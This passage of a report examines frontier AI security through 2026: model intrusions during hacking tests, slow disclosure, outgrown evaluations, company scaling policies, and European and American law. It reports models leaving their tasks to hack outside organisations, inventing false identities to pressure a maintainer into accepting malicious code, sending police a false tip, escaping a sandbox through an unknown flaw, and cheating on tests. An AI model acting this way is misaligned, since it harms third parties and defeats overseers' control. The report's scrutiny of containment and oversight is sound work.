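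One of Meta's models also reached the internet through a configuration error and hacked another company. The testing firm, Irregular, said this involved the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular was also running Google's test in May when Gemini used elementary methods to enter three companies' systems. These failures were not independent, because several developers depended on the same supplier and a mistake there could expose all of them.

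AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on in the test that went wrong there. Claude Mythos 5, again without its safeguards against hacking, was supposed to break into a simulated network. When its first efforts failed, it turned to real people and created false identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. The test had no reliable way to stop the model when it went beyond its task. In a later review, Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that real people were involved. Ladish had worried that persuasive models would be harder to contain than human spies. This incident partly supports that concern, though the model used the false identities on a stranger, not a colleague.

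Other cases happened outside formal security tests. In June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder when it was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that in September an OpenAI model in training got out of an environment without internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

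Some critics of the industry say these were security lapses by the companies, not signs of unusually powerful AI. That criticism is fair in most of the cases. The Anthropic and Meta models needed no skill to reach the internet, and the Philadelphia tip took hardly any ability. But a lapse matters more when the model can hack. An open connection would have been fairly harmless with GPT-3, whereas in 2026 it was enough for a model to enter a stranger's network.

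The companies had switched safeguards off for several of these tests, so the incidents are weak evidence about the products customers use. But the tests are probably the closest public evidence of what a stolen copy could do, because a thief would remove the safeguards too. Containment was also most necessary during these tests, because little else kept the models from reaching the outside world.

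### How long it took to notice

The damage was mostly small. The Medicare portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Philadelphia website marked the false tip as spam. Optimists had predicted that minor failures would come before serious ones and give useful warning, and on the whole this is what happened. But most of these incidents took months to become public, which made them less useful as warnings.

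| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | 30 July | Up to about four months |
| Gemini enters three companies | May | 18 September | About four months |
| Suspected AI agents try to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 123 and 111 days |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |
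| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | Days |
| Claude sends false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |

These delays combine the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it took to tell anyone. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the Medicare incident public after a call with OpenAI's chief executive. He complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, which suggests that the company knew for at least some of the 98 days. Google disclosed its three hacks only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. The Canadian attempts became known because Transluce, an outside research group, searched for them. Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents.

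Anthropic's case shows more clearly how intrusions can go unnoticed when most transcripts aren't reviewed. The company began its investigation only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported three intrusions nine days later. Anthropic already had the records and could search them quickly once it had a reason to. Before that, it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

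Safeguards can also lapse unnoticed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic had meant these filters to stop the kind of misuse it considers most serious.

An attack takes much less time than these delays. A person would need about 20 hours to take over AISI's simulated network, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face over three days. A developer that takes three months to find out that its model has entered someone else's system will learn from the incident but can't prevent the damage.

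### Tests that models have outgrown

Developers want to find dangerous abilities by testing, before any incident. This is becoming harder because the best models now complete nearly every task in some tests. AISI's set of hacking tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process on each task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

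When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, testers learn only the minimum it can do, because a much stronger model would get the same score. Anyone who waits for a clear signal from the tests before tightening security may therefore never get one. In its August report, Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of "Model 2", an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer showed increases in ability.

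Harder tests are expensive to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp said that a harder version of one hacking test would need unpublished software flaws. These cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Other testers said they now sometimes had days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them, so tests may not show how they behave elsewhere.

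A developer can still learn something in other ways. AISI is building simulated networks with active defenders, and Anthropic watches how its own staff use each model. But a test result from one version of a model may not hold for the next. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second simulated network in April, but a newer version completed it in May.

### Danger before release

Many safety tests take place shortly before a model's release. This makes sense if the danger comes from customers, as it does with cars or medicines. But a powerful model can be dangerous earlier, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025. Someone can steal it as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it before the public knows about it, and it can do damage itself while its developer is training it or using it for research. METR pointed out that the risk of theft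 is particularly hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a product or stop using a model internally, but someone may steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

In 2025 this was mostly an argument about the future, but events in 2026 made it concrete. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, and the code-breaking discoveries came from models that no customer could use. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff were already using it heavily for programming, generating data and autonomous tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

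The public can underestimate how dangerous AI has become because it sees only the models that companies choose to release. A company that bases its security on its current products will make the same mistake. It has to protect the strongest model on its servers, even if that model is still being trained. For this reason, METR recommended that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before their own staff start using it widely, and secure its weights before they train a stronger one.

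## What have companies promised, and what does the law require, as models grow more capable?

By 2025 the leading AI companies had published policies on how they would protect their models, and most of these policies named abilities that would require stronger security. Lawmakers in Europe and California built on them. The policies are more definite than OpenAI's remark about WebGPT that the burden of proof should rise, because outsiders can compare them with what a company does later. But each company writes its own policy and can revise it, even just before an expensive requirement takes effect.

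### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, the protection the company must then have, and a fallback if that protection isn't ready. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that have to follow European and Californian rules, gives an example for hacking. The threshold is the ability to carry out damaging cyberattacks without human help, for no more than human experts would cost. A model reaches it if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have SL3 security. Before giving outsiders access, it must check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

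METR offered this only as an illustration and warned that the protections might not be sufficient. But a company that adopted it would be making a promise outsiders could check, because it specifies a number for the test and a RAND level for the protection. The company would also need the security in place before it developed the model, and so before anyone could steal it. By this standard, the leading companies should already have SL3, since Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

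A developer can't test a model it hasn't built, so a promise to secure the model beforehand depends on a forecast. Under METR's template, the developer estimates when its models will reach the next threshold and runs quick tests during training, including one each time effective computing power doubles.

The fallback determines how much a company loses by missing a deadline. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could respond with interim measures that gave the same assurance as the full standard. If those weren't good enough, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the risk was theft, delete the weights. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will try hard to avoid deleting it. It can avoid this by building the security in time, or by changing the threshold, the test or the standard.

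### What five companies have promised

The table compares the security provisions of five companies. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, and from the security standard the company still maintains. The rows for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, use AI Lab Watch's 2025 descriptions. The last two rows describe Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, both from 2025.

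| Company | What triggers stronger security | Attacker to be stopped | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons; further thresholds for new weapons and automated research | Most attackers | State programmes that target the company; sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in areas such as hacking and AI research | Not named | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards |
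| Google DeepMind | A series of "Critical Capability Levels" | From SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability | All levels are recommendations, and adoption may depend on other companies |
| Meta | "High" or "Critical" risk that a model helps cause a catastrophe | Not named | At "Critical", only what is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | None; one standard applies throughout | A "motivated non-state actor" | States |

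xAI's standard makes no promise to tighten security as models improve. Google DeepMind's levels are the easiest to interpret, because they use RAND's scale. They rise to about SL4 when people are largely out of the loop in AI research, but Google DeepMind repeatedly calls them recommendations. OpenAI's "High" standard lists sensible security practices without saying whom they should stop. AI Lab Watch thought they sounded like SL2 or slightly better, and noted that OpenAI had left its "Critical" standard to be defined later.

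None of the five has promised SL5. AI Lab Watch considered even SL3 or SL4 very inadequate for a model that greatly speeds up AI research. If a rival could steal such a model immediately, its developer couldn't slow down for safety without being overtaken.

By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all stated in writing that they might do less if competitors did less, so their promises to tighten security later meant that they would probably do so if competitors did. OpenAI set the strictest conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, it would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable ones, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said only that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

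Anthropic's thresholds also omit hacking. They cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the company's own models, and automated research. No matter how good an Anthropic model becomes at breaking into networks, that ability alone doesn't commit the company to stronger security, even though hacking is the easiest danger to demonstrate in recent models.

### The ASL-3 standard and its insiders

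Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or release models without adequate protection, and grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's SLs.

Anthropic loosened several details of its policy in October 2024. It now allowed six months between tests of its models instead of three. It dropped a promise to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, reasoning that they had not reached a harmful threshold. It also decided that the level it had first set for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help did not justify ASL-3 protection. Reaching that level would now lead to more testing and faster preparation instead. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also lists small failures to follow the first version, such as finishing one round of tests three days late.

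At the same time, Anthropic published an unusually concrete plan for ASL-3 security. Access to the weights would be temporary and require approval from several people. Researchers would get tools that let them work without handling the weights directly. The company would plant fake weights to catch intruders, set up an insider-threat programme and hire outside specialists to simulate attacks, including by insiders. Anthropic said the plans were non-binding but that many of the measures were already in place.

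The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It did not require protection against state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or against about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and on 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened that exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protection for the first time eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

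Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the biological danger that ASL-3 addressed came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a trick that defeated the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Second, few employees were capable of stealing the model, so they added little to the risk. But a single employee could give large numbers of people access to the model by publishing the weights or selling them to someone who publishes them. Insider theft may be unlikely, but Anthropic's first reason doesn't show that it would be harmless.

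AI Lab Watch suspected a simpler explanation, that Anthropic had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old one. It also pointed out that the exception probably covers many people, since it includes anyone who can request access to systems that process the weights. An outside hacker who takes over such a person's account may be able to do whatever that person can do. The timing supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a company about to apply a standard for the first time has good reason to read it closely and may find real mistakes. Either way, the amended standard is weaker than RAND's SL3 in one important respect, because SL3 covers insiders.

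Even the amended standard led to a dispute about whether Anthropic was meeting it. Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' machines. In a public exchange, a critic argued that this gave hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, the opportunity and motive to get at the weights. The critic said a reader of the policy would never expect the standard to exclude these people as "sophisticated insiders". An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the company was protected against everyone the standard covered, including partners' staff who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The employee added that Anthropic would still treat theft by an excluded person as a security incident, but acknowledged not knowing every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

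The critic thought it unlikely that the company was so well protected, but did not know how to investigate further. The answer depends on security inside other companies' data centres, which outsiders can't inspect. Any promise of this kind has the same weakness, even if the company keeps it.

### From ASL-4 to a recommendation for everyone

Anthropic's most ambitious promise was that ASL-4, the next level of security, "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". The company would specify the details later. In March 2025 it named two model abilities that would require more than ASL-3, which were substantially helping a moderately resourced state's weapons programme and dramatically accelerating AI research. It also dropped a commitment to define each level's tests by the time it developed models at the level below.

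By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of entry-level researchers. But it admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A more advanced research threshold required protection against states, but this one did not.

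Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which no longer included the promise to hold back any model without adequate protection. Anthropic explained that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if it stopped while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a promise to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description slightly exaggerates the change, because the earlier policy already allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without similar protection.

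The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is largest where models are most dangerous:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
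| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses | Probably about SL4 |
| Automating AI research | Research projects on "unprecedented levels of security"; logs of all critical development work | Probably about SL4, plus controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

The second threshold is CB-2, and Anthropic was not certain that Mythos 5.1 fell below it. The March 2025 policy required security beyond ASL-3 for a model that crossed the corresponding threshold, but Anthropic could meet its commitment under the present plan without making the weights harder to steal.

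Even the industry recommendation of SL4 may not be strong enough for its purpose. For automated research, Anthropic wants developers to show that a model won't significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, even if a team backed by a leading state steals the weights. But SL4 is not meant to stop such a state's top-priority operations, and stealing a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious top priority.

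The research threshold is also demanding. A model can reach it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI tools could be speeding up research dramatically without meeting the doubling condition, as long as other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate constant.

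Anthropic still makes some firm commitments, but they depend on what its rivals do. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model capable of automating research, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them, delaying its own model if necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that these commitments leave out the most likely case, in which a close competitor has weaker protections. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

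### Is a flexible promise better?

Anthropic's best argument for flexibility is that the people who wrote the early thresholds knew very little about the models those thresholds would cover. If Anthropic had kept the threshold for self-copying, for example, it might have had to spend heavily on protecting a model that it no longer considered dangerous enough to need it. Precise tests also went out of date quickly. A company that follows a mistaken rule wastes effort that could have gone toward a real danger, and its staff may stop taking the rules seriously.

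Competition is a further reason, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival with weaker security. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes that being honest about these constraints is better than making a commitment the company won't keep. But GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

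Companies can still make progress under a flexible plan. Anthropic now publishes a "roadmap" of goals with target dates, and by April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had planned. In October it finished a goal for testing its safeguards almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But that goal concerned misuse by customers. The roadmap's target date for a broad improvement in security was July 2027, about six months after the earliest date when Anthropic had said automated research might arrive.

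Critics reply that the early policies were valuable because they were inflexible. thezvi argued that the ASLs were meant to force Anthropic to keep an expensive promise or admit to breaking it. Under the new policy, the company has to make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, and it usually judges the argument itself. An outside reviewer must examine its risk report if the report covers a model capable of automating research and leaves out important information, but the reviewer can't block a release.

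The revisions have gone in both directions. In version 3.0, the threshold for new weapons required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The July version requires damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so a less dangerous model would now cross it. OpenAI also tightened its practices as it neared a threshold, and paused internal work on Astra on 7 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 18 August the work still had to meet a new security standard before it could resume.

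But OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the rewrite came as OpenAI's models approached or crossed thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. OpenAI described the rewrite as part of a general tightening. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life, beginning with sandboxes to contain it during research. These may well be better than what the old framework would have required. Still, OpenAI had not defined its "Critical" security standard in 2025, so anyone who relied on the framework then could not have known what protection Astra would get.

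These cases suggest that a threshold influences what a company does when a model approaches it. Anthropic put most of its ASL-3 plan into effect, and OpenAI stopped valuable work. But the companies settled how much protection to provide only when it was nearly due, and by then they knew what they would have to spend or give up. Companies have therefore been fairly reliable in keeping promises to do something about security at a threshold, but much less reliable in keeping promises to stop a particular attacker. Anthropic made the most ambitious of these promises, to stop state attackers, and withdrew it as a unilateral commitment before any model had officially triggered it.

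A company can also do more than it promised. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and moved staff to security and other safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). The policy didn't require it either. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sacrifice some progress for safety, but weaker evidence that they would do so if a competitor were about to overtake them. Amodei considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants legally enforceable standards.

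### What European law requires

The European Union has the strongest law on this subject. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the equipment it runs on. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

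The Act doesn't define "adequate". A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and takes account of its models' present and expected abilities. It can add protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

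Security under the Code should therefore rise with capability, and the duty begins during training. METR's template, which follows the Code closely, always includes at least one tier of danger beyond the developer's current models. But METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the tiers or the protection each one needs. Two companies with equally dangerous models could choose to defend against different attackers and both claim to comply. How strict the law is will depend on whether the Commission is willing to reject a company's choice, which it has had the power to do only since August.

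The Code also exempts a developer from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Suppose a company's model scores 60 on some overall measure of ability and the best published model scores 50. The company must protect its model. If someone then publishes a model that scores 65, the duty lapses, because a thief could download something better. This exemption is sensible and proportionate as long as the developer compares dangerous skills and not just overall ability. The duty also ends if the developer publishes the weights itself, though other parts of the Code still require it to judge the risk of publication acceptable first.

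### What American law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by outsiders or its own staff.

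SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A company must describe its thresholds, but the law doesn't specify what protection a model needs once it crosses one. If a large developer breaks its published framework, though, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Had the law been in force in May 2025, it would probably have allowed Anthropic to exclude more insiders from ASL-3.

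A law that punishes broken promises may also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, called the framework weaker than the policy and said it contains no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered Calvin at length and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its delay in releasing Mythos and its support for SB 53. These decisions are good reasons to think that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but they don't make its more ambitious policy enforceable. To find out what a company must do by law, an outsider has to read the document it published for that purpose.

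New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it too relies mainly on frameworks that the companies write. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, instead of California's usual 15 days. That could make delays shorter than they were in 2026, but only for incidents that meet the legal definition and that the company has noticed.

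The main federal agreement is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its main steps are internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord also advocated something similar to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as employees. Such evaluators could check security claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, including the disputed claim about Anthropic's partners.

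*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on AI. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced a revision that would leave in place state laws that are more protective, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). She had not yet released the full text.

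Both parties support bills that would require companies to have a risk framework, but the law firm Crowell & Moring considers their scope and timing uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House. The firm's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on the safety of frontier models. Amodei wants such a law to let regulators stop the training or release of a model that fails safety requirements. Neither California's SB 53 nor the White House accord grants that power.

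## Has security risen along with capability so far?

The prediction that companies will tighten security as AI improves can now be checked against more than two years of evidence. Models became far more capable between 2024 and December 2026, and the companies added many protections. But experts' estimates of how strong an attacker the companies could stop rose slowly, if at all, and Anthropic concluded in 2026 that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences.

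### What outsiders can measure

An outsider could judge a company's security by which attackers it can stop, how much it spends on security, how many people work on it, or how often something goes wrong. There is little public evidence on any of these, and most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

RAND's levels measure whether an attacker would get the weights, which is what matters most. But developers don't publish their levels, and the occasional estimates come from different people, who may apply the scale differently.

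Spending would show most directly whether companies are willing to pay for protection. Anthropic described its security work at length in August 2026 without saying what it cost. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was investing heavily in security and privacy, according to البوابة التقنية's *OpenAI تستنفر دفاعاتها السيبرانية خوفًا من تجسس الشركات الصينية* (2025), but it gave no figure there. Outsiders can't use these statements to compare either company's security spending with what it spent in earlier years or what it spends on training. Even a full series of figures could mislead, because a company that doubles its security budget while tripling the number of machines it must protect spends a third less on each machine.

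Figures on security staff are almost as scarce. Anthropic has said it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. That is a large group, but the move was temporary and only some of the engineers worked on security.

Incident counts are hard to interpret because a company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Anthropic reported three intrusions by its models in July 2026 only because it had gone back through more than 141,000 test runs.

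### From SL2 to nearly SL3

Thiergart gave the earliest public estimate of security across the whole industry in a talk published on 30 May 2025. She put most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3, but thought a few of the most advanced might have begun work on SL4 and some were much further behind.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The table lists these estimates and the main security measures of the period alongside what models could do at the time.

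| Date | What models could do | Security estimates and measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Models pass the average score of PhD holders on AISI's biology questions | RAND judges that no company can yet reach SL5; OpenAI starts to limit which staff can learn about new algorithms |
| May to July 2025 | Someone uses OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system | Thiergart puts most developers between SL2 and SL3; Anthropic activates ASL-3; OpenAI blocks unapproved internet connections |
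| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in hacking | Anthropic protects its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, under ASL-3 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview takes over AISI's simulated company network | Anthropic starts a company-wide security effort |
| August 2026 | OpenAI can't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra | OpenAI pauses work on Astra; Anthropic's standard is still ASL-3 |
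| September 2026 | OpenAI grades Astra as "Critical" | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models |
| December 2026 | Unreleased models find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The Financial Times puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |

The two estimates are eighteen months apart and they overlap. A company that had nearly reached SL3 in 2025 could be just below it in 2026 without having improved its security, while one that had only just met SL2 could have gained almost a full level.

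Models' hacking ability grew quickly over the same period. AISI has two estimates of how fast the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles: every eight months and every 4.7 months. Over eighteen months, that length would have grown almost fivefold at the slower rate and about fourteenfold at the faster one.

RAND's security levels are far apart. An SL3 attacker can spend a hundred times as much on one operation as an SL2 attacker, so moving up even part of a level may take a great deal of work. The comparison above therefore doesn't show that security improved fourteen times more slowly than hacking, or support any similar ratio.

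A company also has to keep improving its security to stay at the same level on RAND's scale. RAND defines each class of attacker by its people, time and money, and ten professional criminals with a good hacking model can do more in a few months than the same ten could in 2024. So if OpenAI and Anthropic did stay at about the same level, they were probably still building better defences.

AI Lab Watch thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of summer 2025. The two companies had roughly reached that level by December 2026, when their own models were well over a year more advanced. Anthropic's policy now recommends about SL4 for any developer whose model can replace the rare experts a weapons programme needs, and the company is not certain that Mythos 5.1 lacks that ability.

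### How good is the evidence for SL3?

The Financial Times didn't name the two people behind its rating, but it also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the two companies' security. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She considered this well below what a company needs against a state like China. Rosen may have drawn on the same assessments as the unnamed sources, so her view may not be independent of theirs.

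Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thought that the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI said that the security of its models was one of its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some using AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. In the reported replies, neither company disputed the rating. Companies have good reasons not to discuss their defences with a newspaper, but a company that had reached SL4 would also have had a good reason to say so.

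The Financial Times rated Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, and Anthropic's own documents make that rating more believable. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, so a company that did little more than meet it would be at about that level. OpenAI has published less that could confirm or contradict its rating.

### OpenAI's early tightening

OpenAI began to restrict information inside the company in the summer of 2024, under a policy known as "information tenting". Staff could discuss a sensitive project only with people who belonged to its "tent". According to Babel's *FT*, which summarises a Financial Times article of July 2025, employees building the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing the model in shared office space.

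Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that by July 2025 OpenAI had gone further, installing fingerprint scanners, strengthening physical security at its data centres and blocking computers from connecting to the internet without approval. It had also hired a new head of information security from the defence contractor Palantir and put a retired general, Paul Nakasone, on its board to oversee protection against cyber threats.

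People at OpenAI told the Financial Times that the work had sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying its models by distillation. But البوابة التقنية reports that OpenAI said no specific incident had prompted the changes. Both accounts may be partly right, since the work began before DeepSeek's release. OpenAI seems to have been worried mainly about losing its secrets to competitors, whereas the prediction assumes that a company tightens security because its models have become more dangerous. Fear of competitors can have the same effect as long as the most dangerous models are also the most valuable.

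Blocking connections by default is one of the more important measures, because a thief has to get the weights out somehow. But any exception can leave a way out. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, they had almost no network access. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that they could only install software packages, through a program that OpenAI hosted internally. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to escape.

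### Anthropic's effort from April 2026

Anthropic made its largest known effort to improve security in early April 2026, when its security team directed the whole company to harden its defences, ahead of other work (including research) where necessary.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's staff were using so many autonomous agents that its usual access controls and monitoring no longer worked well. The company was also adding computing infrastructure too fast for a security team of fixed size to keep up.

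The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old configurations and tightened the isolated environments where its own work runs.

This effort is the best evidence that a company will put security ahead of other work before it is forced to. Product teams stopped building most new features. Some researchers left the early and late stages of model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

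The improvements also show what Anthropic had been missing. By April 2026, its ASL-3 standard had been in force for more than ten months, and the company considered itself highly protected against most attackers. Yet at least some of its clusters did not block outgoing traffic by default, and too many accounts had standing access to sensitive systems. Either the standard allowed these weaknesses or Anthropic had not noticed how serious they were. Either way, a company can meet its own standard and still have a lot of basic security work to do.

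Anthropic later wrote that the April effort also did not cover evaluations, particularly those run by outside firms. From that same month, Claude models were entering other organisations' systems during such tests.

When Anthropic discovered those intrusions in July, it paused its outside hacking tests and, briefly, its internal ones. It built a classifier to detect when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly finds an internet connection. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment was closed.

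Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August. A search of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of a sandbox, but it did find several configuration errors that models had made use of. None of these had led to external damage.

### OpenAI's pauses over Astra

OpenAI tightened its security within four weeks in 2026. On 21 July it disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and announced strict controls on further hacking tests while it repaired the flaws. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. By 18 August it had also paused part of its training and required the Astra work to meet a new security standard before resuming.

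In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.

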